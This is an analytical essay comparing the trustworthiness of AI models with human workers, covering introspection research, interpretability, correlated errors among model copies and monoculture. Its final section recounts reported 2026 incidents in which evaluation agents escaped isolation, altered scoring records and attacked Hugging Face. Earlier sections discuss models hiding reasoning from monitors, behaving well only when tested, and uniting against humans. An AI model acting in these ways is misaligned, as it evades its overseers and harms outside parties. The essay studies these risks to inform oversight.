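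The known range of human abilities applies to individuals, and organised groups have gone far beyond it. Nobody who had studied only what individuals can do would have predicted the atomic bomb. Hanson could fairly say that human technology has always produced unprecedented abilities. But the bomb took more than 100,000 people about three years, whereas a new ability in a trained model is available to anyone who can run it, in as many copies as they can afford.

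Long experience of people helps less with motives, since people are capable of almost anything from self-sacrifice to mass murder. But it does show how common different kinds of misconduct are, which is why insurers can sell employers cover against staff theft. A new model has no such history. How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task, and a successor trained differently may cheat at quite different rates.

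## Whether AI systems are more opaque than people

A bank that hires a clerk with no employment history can ask the clerk to explain their decisions, watch them work and set them tests. Developers can do the same with a new model, and they can also examine its internal workings. People are harder to understand by some of these methods than most of us assume.

### How well people explain themselves

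Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when the researchers asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly whether the pairs had affected their answers, about a third of the students said they probably had. For some words, though, many more students claimed to have been influenced than could have been.

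In another study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices much as an observer would, by thinking of a plausible cause. These explanations are right when the real cause is obvious and plausible.

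People can even explain choices they didn't make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographed faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% in all. They explained the false choices as confidently as the real ones, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) found the same effect, called choice blindness, when they secretly swapped jams and teas. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

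Recent evidence is more favourable to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, which varied in nine attributes such as size or plot. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned money for accuracy, described that person's reasons less accurately than the person did, so people were not merely inferring their reasons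 from their own behaviour.

These findings are compatible because people can often report what they weighed deliberately but miss influences that wouldn't occur to them as reasons. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'.

### How well models explain themselves

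Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on chains of thought in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. Whenever the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The team also trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to use the hints on more than 99% of the questions, but in most settings their chains of thought mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

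The models in the first test mentioned the real influence more often than Nisbett and Wilson's students did, but their task was easier, because a professor's opinion is an obvious reason to change an answer and Nisbett and Wilson would expect a person to report it. The rates are also hard to interpret. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching the text for the hint can mislead because a model may mention one that had no influence. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews earlier work, adds that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out a key factor, and that model families differ sharply in this respect.

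Researchers can check a model's reports about its reasons more directly when they know what those reasons are. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes a test much like Morris's, in which researchers trained language models on choices that followed a random set of weights. A model might learn to care a great deal about one attribute of a home and hardly at all about another. Researchers cannot give a person a random set of preferences in this way. When asked how heavily they would weigh each attribute, the models could report this effectively. Further training made their reports more accurate, including reports on preferences that the researchers had not put there.

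A model could still do all this without examining its own internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models do examine it. Lindsey, at Anthropic, recorded the activity pattern that a word such as "dust" produces inside a model, added that pattern to the model's activity in another conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best injection strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the right concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to notice one.

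So a "yes" from this model is good evidence that a thought was injected, but a "no" is only weak evidence that none was. If Lindsey had injected a thought in half of the trials, and the model had denied every injection it failed to identify, a denial would have lowered the probability of an injection from 50% to only about 44%. The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it was aware of the injected concept.

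Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, replaced its answer with a random word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models typically replied that it was an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. Injecting the concept afterwards had no such effect, which suggests that the model used some trace of its earlier intention. Without the injection, models usually noticed the swap, while most people in choice blindness experiments don't. However, a random word is easier to spot than a second face, and people would also notice if the face they chose were replaced with an unrelated object.

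Confabulation also differs from concealment. The shoppers had nothing to hide, whereas a Wells Fargo clerk could have explained a forged signature but had good reason not to. Anyone trying to learn an agent's motives has to worry about both.

### Looking inside

Nisbett and Wilson could show that the word pairs had influenced their students as a group, but they couldn't tell which students. To find out, they would have had to return each student to the start and test them without the pairs. A researcher can run a model again from the same state without the hint, as many times as needed to allow for chance. Researchers can also read every weight, or change one internal pattern and see how that affects the answer. They can't do any of this with a person, so AI systems are far more open to investigation in this respect.

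But having access to billions of numbers does not mean understanding them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates some of a model's internal activity into words. As a model processes text, each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token. The lens estimates how a small change in this list would change the model's chance of producing each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later, averaged over a thousand sample texts. The highest-scoring words are those the model is disposed to say, whether or not it ever says them.

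Gurnee's team could see with the lens that a model had noticed a bug in code, or identified suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it. During safety tests, they found signs of panic and thoughts about leverage that did not appear explicitly in the model's output. They found the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model that had learned to write malicious code.

This comes close to direct evidence of a motive, although a model might also represent trickery without intending any. A training experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives stronger evidence that such words are linked to behaviour. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its conduct then improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the corresponding internal representations largely undid the improvement. The concepts the model could report were also guiding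 what it did, whereas the reasons the shoppers gave for choosing their stockings had not guided their choices.

Gurnee's team considers the lens only approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network, and it misses most of the model's internal features. It would also be poor at revealing motives that people have no word for, which are the kind Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

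Gurnee's team sometimes found representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" during a safety test, a sign that the model had recognised the test. Removing these representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. An employer can't do the same to a clerk who suspects that an auditor is watching. But the result also means that good behaviour in other tests may have depended on the model knowing that they were tests.

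Reading a model's chain of thought has become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra's model card calls the drop in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. These findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

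OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But a fall in detected misbehaviour is harder to interpret when the model has also become better at avoiding detection, because better behaviour and better concealment could each reduce the number of flags. An employer would have the same difficulty with a clerk who had become both more honest and better at hiding misconduct.

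Future models may be even more opaque. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass the network's internal activity through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more work before it writes anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that Astra itself alarmed them less than the prospect that other companies might extend the technique until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Unlike human brains, AI systems are designed by people, so their opacity depends partly on what developers decide to build.

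### Predicting people and models

Knowing a great deal about people's circumstances doesn't make their lives very predictable. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the children were 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. The teams could use any method, and had almost 13,000 variables covering more than 4,000 families from the child's birth to age nine. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best predictions scored only about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well.

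This is useful evidence against the idea that people are transparent, but it isn't a fair comparison with tests of AI. Whether a family faces eviction depends on landlords, employers and illness as well as on the family's dispositions. People can be quite predictable in a particular situation even if nobody can say where they will be in six years. An AI system's future would also be hard to predict if it depended on which companies bought the system and what they used it for.

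Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied a more limited kind of prediction. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements over 79 kinds of task. They built a statistical model of how people generalise and compared its predictions with the answers of eight language models.

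People generalised wrongly about AI models in cases where they would seldom be wrong about another person. One model answered a question about consumer spending correctly but failed a basic sum. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. B is more capable, but a user who has seen both at work may give A only arithmetic and trust B with all three subjects. If the questions are evenly divided among the subjects, A gets everything right and B gets a third of its questions wrong. An examiner could safely infer that a student who can do multivariable calculus can also do single-variable calculus, because students nearly always learn the single-variable kind first.

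In the real data, larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes mattered little. When people used a model whenever they thought it more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 did best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When they required 99% confidence, GPT-4 did worst, because people had become overconfident about it after seeing a little of what it could do, though its score of 0.379 was only slightly below the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues tested models that are now old, and did not test how well people predict other people's answers. Their results show that intuitions about ability can mislead people about AI systems, but they don't show how much larger these errors are than the ones we make about each other.

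### Whether tests can ever be enough

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks that no amount of testing or inspection could show that an AI system has the right goals, and that we can never know whether it has learned a misaligned version of them until after it misbehaves. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he gives the example of a model that might have learned either to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie. Both rules fit the same evidence until that moment. There are infinitely many rules like the second, but researchers can run only a finite number of tests, and they can't safely give a model real power over humanity to see what it does.

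That date has passed, but one can always choose a later one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about emeralds in the 1950s. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but also the hypothesis that they are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The same is true of a bridge that has stood for a century or a clerk who has been honest for 30 years. People still have good reasons to consider some of these hypotheses much more likely than others. If the mere existence of the less likely ones made AI alignment impossible, it would make trust in people impossible too.

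The reasons may be weaker for AI, however. Few honest clerks have ever become fraudsters on a date fixed in advance, and a new clerk is human like the earlier ones. With a model, we have to rely more on what we know about training. Training is unlikely to produce a rule about a future date that never affected the model's score. But models do learn to behave differently under other conditions, as did the one that misbehaved when the conversation turned to fishing. A model that can recognise tests could learn the rule "behave well when this is a test". That hypothesis is worrying because it is plausible, unlike most of Arvan's infinitely many hypotheses.

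Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a system behaves well only when it recognises a test, and a 90% chance that it behaves well everywhere. Suppose also that a system of the first kind recognises each test independently of the others and misbehaves in every test it fails to recognise. The table gives the probability that the system is of the first kind after it has passed every test.

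| Share of tests the system would recognise | After 10 tests | After 50 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 3.7% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 0.01% | almost 0 |

Arvan's pessimism is justified in the first row, where more testing achieves nothing. In the last two rows, testing works well even though infinitely many other hypotheses still fit the results. The same table would apply to a clerk who steals only when no auditor is present, which is why banks do some audits without warning. Developers have to find out which row describes their model, which is difficult when the model conceals its suspicions.

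Inspecting a network can help distinguish between two rules that have produced the same behaviour so far, because they may work differently inside it. For example, a system that switches from honesty to lying under some condition must have a way to detect that condition. Arvan objects that researchers can inspect a network in only a tiny fraction of the situations it might face. This rules out proof, but the evidence can still make one hypothesis much more likely than another.

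Arvan thinks that we can get adequately aligned behaviour from AI systems only as we get it from people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. His own argument counts against this remedy. A system that obeys because it fears punishment will produce the same evidence as one that will obey only until nobody can punish it. This second possibility is realistic, since people with enough power often behave that way. Kolt also doubts that AI agents value anything a penalty could take away, which gives another reason to question whether punishment would deter them. And if a misaligned system hides its goals until it can do serious harm, as Arvan expects, punishment may come too late.

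Part of his comparison with people holds despite these objections. A bank can require two employees to open the vault without first proving that its staff are honest. Developers can likewise restrict what an AI system can do without first determining its goals, though they need a fairly good idea of its abilities to know which restrictions will work.

### The double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued that some proposals for regulating automated decisions set an unrealistically high standard for machines because their supporters overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. We accept a judge's explanation in terms of beliefs, aims and reasons, and don't ask what the judge's neurons were doing. Zerilli and colleagues drew on Dennett's intentional stance to argue that we should expect the same kind of explanation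 from algorithms.

This is persuasive when an explanation is meant to justify a decision. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income is too low, the applicant can check that reason against the bank's rules. A sound reason justifies the refusal even if something else prompted it, whether a clerk or a program made the decision.

This argument is less persuasive when the purpose is to predict what the decision-maker will do next. For that, we need to know what produced the behaviour, and a plausible reason that had no influence doesn't help and may mislead us. We often accept people's stated reasons for this purpose too, but we can check them against references, colleagues' opinions and long experience of other people. We have much less of this evidence for a new model. Developers who ask to see its internal workings as well as its stated reasons are partly making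 up for the missing evidence, and they would probably ask the same of a clerk if they could.

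## What changes when one model runs as many copies

An AI system's unexpected motive could do more damage than a clerk's, even if it were no stranger and no harder to discover. If a bank runs a thousand copies of one model, they may all have the same character, whereas a thousand clerks would differ. This argument is about consequences, so it doesn't depend on where the motive came from.

### A thousand agents

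Take 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of acting on some bad motive. On average, 10 of them will act, whether they are people or copies. But the actual number can stray much further from 10 if the agents tend to act alike. Let *N* be the number of agents, *p* the chance that each one acts, and *r* the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if they act independently and 1 if they always do the same thing. The variance of the number who act is

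*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the number typically falls from its average. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that harm grows with the square of the number of agents that act, so ten agents acting together do 100 times as much harm as one.

| Correlation | Average number who act | Standard deviation | Average harm |
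|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 | 209 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | 1,099 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 10,000 |

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of acting. If they act independently, the chance that 30 or more of them act is less than one in a million. If their behaviour is perfectly correlated, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 act and a 99% chance that none do.

Correlation between copies matters when many bad acts together can do something that a few can't, such as bankrupting a bank. If each act does the same harm regardless of the others, correlation adds no harm on average. Correlation also removes the warning a bank would get from independent clerks, because it would almost certainly catch a few of them and tighten its controls. With perfectly correlated copies, the bank will probably see nothing wrong until all of them act.

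How strongly copies of a model are correlated depends on why they misbehave. If a model breaks rules in 1% of its tasks because of chance or details of the task, copies working on unrelated tasks will misbehave about as independently as clerks. If the 1% is instead the chance that the model has a motive on which every copy would act, the correlation is 1. Many cases fall in between. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of having a flaw that makes a tenth of its copies misbehave. Each copy still has a 1% chance of misbehaving, and the correlation between any two copies is about 0.09.

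*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one hostile prompt or unfamiliar situation could set off every agent built on the same model. But agents in the same situation may still behave differently. For example, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Correlation also weakens oversight. If three reviewers each miss 10% of faults independently, only 0.1% of faults will get past all three. If they all miss the same faults, 10% will get past, so the second and third reviewers add nothing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this to software that AI systems both write and test, where a model that overlooks a kind of fault when writing code may also overlook it when testing.

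Different models make many of the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using different models as reviewers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance, and 42% of the time on another, compared with 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

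Researchers can express this as the number of independent votes a panel is worth. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r*, that number is *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]. The expression in brackets also appears in the formula for the thousand agents. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for judges to AI models judging how pairs of sentences were related. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check product labels in online shops.

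| Panel | Average error correlation | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Ten judges based on five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 judge configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

At a correlation of 0.56, two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults would together miss about 6%, instead of 1%.

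Kohli also tested how much people can trust a unanimous panel. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows if the voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns as Kohli's models should have been right about 94% of the time. The actual panel was right 72% of the time, hardly better than its best member. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

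A panel's accuracy depends on how accurate its members are as well as how independent their votes are. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small open models, so a mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes. Its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three leading models in the table were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes, but they were right 93.3% of the time because each was much more accurate. A developer may therefore have to choose between accurate reviewers and independent ones.

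Several models can also make the same error when another model has the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

### How much of this is due to hard questions

These figures may exaggerate how much models have in common. If two unconnected models each get 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, and half the questions are easy, each model is right half the time. Both will be wrong on 41% of the questions, rather than the 25% their overall accuracy would suggest. Their errors have a correlation of 0.64 only because both tend to miss the hard questions.

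Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, re-analysed the two leaderboards that Kim's team used and allowed for each question's difficulty. Most of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared, and some of it reversed. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, a mistake that all of them shared made the question look hard. Adding more varied models made the correlation reappear. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently elaborate account of what independent models would do can explain away any amount of agreement, so the choice of baseline always affects the result.

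Some of the other studies avoid part of this problem. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about each item, and on his main dataset this explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models and corrected for how tempting each wrong answer was. They measured how different two models were by compressing samples of their writing together, since texts with common patterns compress better. The most different pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than expected by chance, but their excess agreement was about half that of the most similar pairs.

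A similar dispute concerns open-ended writing, where researchers had described models as an "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of the similarity in the models' responses came from answering the same prompt, though some remained after they accounted for this.

For oversight, the reason for a shared error often makes little difference, because a fault that every reviewer finds hard to spot will get through anyway. The reason matters more for the comparison with people, who also tend to fail on hard questions. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which is about twice the models' figure but only about half of the ten votes that fully independent people would provide. The comparison may favour people, since the majority opinion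 of 100 people defined the right answer.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a much larger difference between models and people. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. But Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), so two forecasters who answer the same questions will have correlated errors even if their forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happened and two forecasters picked numbers at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would correlate at about 0.86. The comparison with people therefore holds only if the earlier research measured errors in the same way.

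Spiro also found that the models' biases across five topics resembled those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT existed. This suggests that the models learned the biases from people, though five topics are too few to be sure.

All of these studies measured mistakes, and two models that misread the same sentence don't necessarily share a motive such as a willingness to deceive. The studies do show that buying models from several companies gives less protection than one would expect from the number of companies. Copies of a single model would presumably give even less.

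### Why everyone may choose the same model

Competition can reduce the variety of models in use. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They proved that decisions can be worse overall when every firm uses the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement.

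In a simple example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good, and chance determines which firm chooses first. Each firm's own recruiter independently ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, while a shared program does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, both methods rank the good applicant second or third with equal probability. If the firms use their own recruiters, one of them hires the good applicant 88% of the time. If both use the program, this falls to 85%, because when the first firm hires a bad applicant, the second chooses from the same mistaken ranking.

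Each firm would still choose the program, whatever its rival does. If the rival uses the program, a firm has a 42.5% chance of getting the good applicant with the program and 40.5% with its own recruiter. If the rival uses a recruiter, the chances are 50.5% and 44%. So both firms adopt the program and each has a 42.5% chance, lower than the 44% each would have if both used recruiters.

The loss is small here, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it studied. Individual applicants can still suffer, because applying elsewhere helps much less when the other firms use the same model (*Monoculture Robust Learning*, 2026). In a simulation by Kim's team, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants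 got no interview. If the firms had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%, though sensible firms would agree to some extent about who was unsuitable.

A bank can't assume that its competitors use a different model. If one model is slightly better than the rest, many banks will have reason to use it, and an unexpected motive in that model would be present at every bank that does.

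### Safeguards that rely on separate people

Many of the institutions that protect people from each other assume that those people judge and act separately. A court picks jurors who don't know the defendant, so that all twelve are unlikely to share one juror's prejudice. An audit relies on the auditor having no part in any fraud and noticing what the bookkeeper overlooked. If the bookkeeper and the auditor are copies of one model, they may make the same judgments, so the auditor could miss the bookkeeper's errors or go along with the fraud.

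The separation of powers also requires the parties to have comparable power. James Madison argued in 1788 that each branch should have the means and the motive to resist the others. If a legislature, a court and a ministry all relied on the same model to draft their decisions, they would still be legally separate, but they might all miss an error or bias that the model introduced.

Conspiracies among people are fragile because any member can inform on the others. If each member independently has a 5% chance of doing so, a conspiracy of 20 has a 36% chance of staying secret, and a conspiracy of 100 has a 0.6% chance. If the members are copies that either all inform or all stay silent, the chance of secrecy is 95% however many there are.

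Fear of punishment also restrains people, partly because those who see a colleague go to prison can imagine the same happening to them. Even if a penalty could deter one copy of a model, which Kolt doubts, it would not affect the other copies unless somebody told them about it or retrained the model.

All of these safeguards have to work before the damage is done, which is harder when the copies work quickly. A clerk who opens two false accounts a day will have opened about 60 by the time of a monthly audit. If 1,000 copies each worked a hundred times faster, they could open 6 million in that time. The bank could use other AI systems to check the accounts continuously, but this helps only if those systems don't share the copies' blind spots or motives.

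### People who act alike

People don't always act independently either. Thousands of Wells Fargo employees committed similar frauds because they faced similar sales goals. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's best-known obedience experiment, 26 of 40 people followed orders to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest voltage. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023, as each tried to get their money out before the others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers worked separately from the same specification, yet their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

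The formula for the thousand agents therefore applies to both people and copies, with different values of *r*, so in this respect they differ in degree. Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation, so a large organisation has to worry about what its staff have in common.

The difference in correlation could still matter a great deal, because when people act alike, somebody usually refuses. Fourteen of Milgram's 40 subjects stopped before the end. People who act alike also tend to do so because of something outside themselves, such as an order, a rumour or a sales target, which others can notice and sometimes remove. Copies can share a disposition from training with no such outside cause for others to notice. Once nobody is left to object, the difference of degree might become what Adler calls a superficial difference in kind.

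Copies can also have conflicting aims when they do their jobs, as when one negotiates rent for a landlord and another for the tenant. An unexpected motive can make copies rivals or allies, depending on its goal. If each copy aims for a high score for itself, they are rivals whenever only one can win. If they all aim for the same change in the world, they are natural allies, even if they never communicate.

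Copies of one model may also be good at acting together without communicating. In the coordination games in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models were much better than people at choosing the same action when the game rewarded it, but much worse at choosing different actions. Hanson himself listed ease of coordination among the things that make agents harder to control.

### Whether AI systems would take sides together

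Some of Hanson's readers think stories about AI takeover are wrong to treat all AI systems as one side. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they united, but they show no sign of doing so, because they don't think of themselves as a group and their interests divide them. These readers expect AI systems to be divided too, so future struggles for power would be between mixed groups of people and machines. The argument extends Hanson's complaint in Quillette about "othering", since people who fear a group often see its members as alike.

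In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, Barnett compares AI systems to genetically engineered people who are much cleverer than the rest of us. He expects that both would mostly work within existing institutions instead of overthrowing them.

A comment under *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk* replies that AI systems could want different things and still unite against humans. If they all differ from humans in some systematic way, "AI systems against humans" is the most obvious dividing line. Any other coalition, such as humans and most AI systems against one AI system, would leave its members wondering who would be next. Its example is European colonisers, who took land from native peoples even while at war with each other.

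The history is more mixed than this suggests. Cortés conquered the Aztec capital with the help of many thousands of Tlaxcalans, and both the French and the British had native allies in North America. So colonisers and natives did form coalitions, as Hanson's readers would expect. But native peoples still lost most of their land, so disunity among powerful newcomers doesn't guarantee safety for everyone else.

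Clever people are a better comparison for AI systems from rival developers than for copies of one model. Clever people have different upbringings, families and ambitions, whereas copies start with identical weights and differ only in their instructions and what has happened to them since. Whether those differences are enough to keep copies from uniting depends on the motive. The coalition argument is therefore a good objection to assuming that all AI systems will unite, but a weaker objection to the worry that a thousand copies of one model will.

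### One correction for every copy

Identical copies are also easier to oversee, because a test of one copy is evidence about all of them, while a test of one clerk is little evidence about the next. If a model misbehaves in 1% of situations, a developer who tests it in 300 independent situations has about a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour. The developer can then retrain the model once and replace every copy, whereas a bank that discovers why its clerks forge signatures still has to change the conduct of thousands of people.

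Tests can still miss a motive, and retraining can hide it. A mistaken correction also reaches every copy. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A developer that has publicly released a model's weights can't correct the copies that other people run.

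## What the incidents of 2026 show about motives

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to write to each other. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Most of them were copies of a single model. They left tens of thousands of messages and the text of their reasoning, so investigators could examine their motives in unusual detail.

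### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use one particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, any other method counted as failure. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it had switched off safeguards it uses in its products. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sealed-off computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

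Some of the tasks were probably impossible, though unintentionally. No model has ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could leave notes in a shared store of software packages, and it asked for ideas. Other agents answered, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task.

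The agents didn't simply submit the flag, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have received full marks immediately. Instead they spent days looking for ways to make the flag seem honestly obtained, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, largely because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

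### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. In its classification, 97 agents cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited getting a solution or records of earlier attempts, and 21 cited helping other agents. An agent could give several reasons. The model classified the scorer as the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%.

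OpenAI gives a simpler account, saying that the agents were looking to cheat by finding the solutions online. Most agents had both reasons, but the investigators' account explains more, because many agents were already confident that their task had no solution. It also fits what the agents did before the attack, which was mostly replacing the programs they were supposed to hack, altering the record of their work or interfering with the scoring.

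The investigators are much less sure of the figures. They had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They therefore left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and didn't check its classification of motives in detail. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report, though they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions.

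The agent's main motive is easy to understand. A student who has stolen exam answers but also has to show the working might break into the examiner's office for the same reason. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

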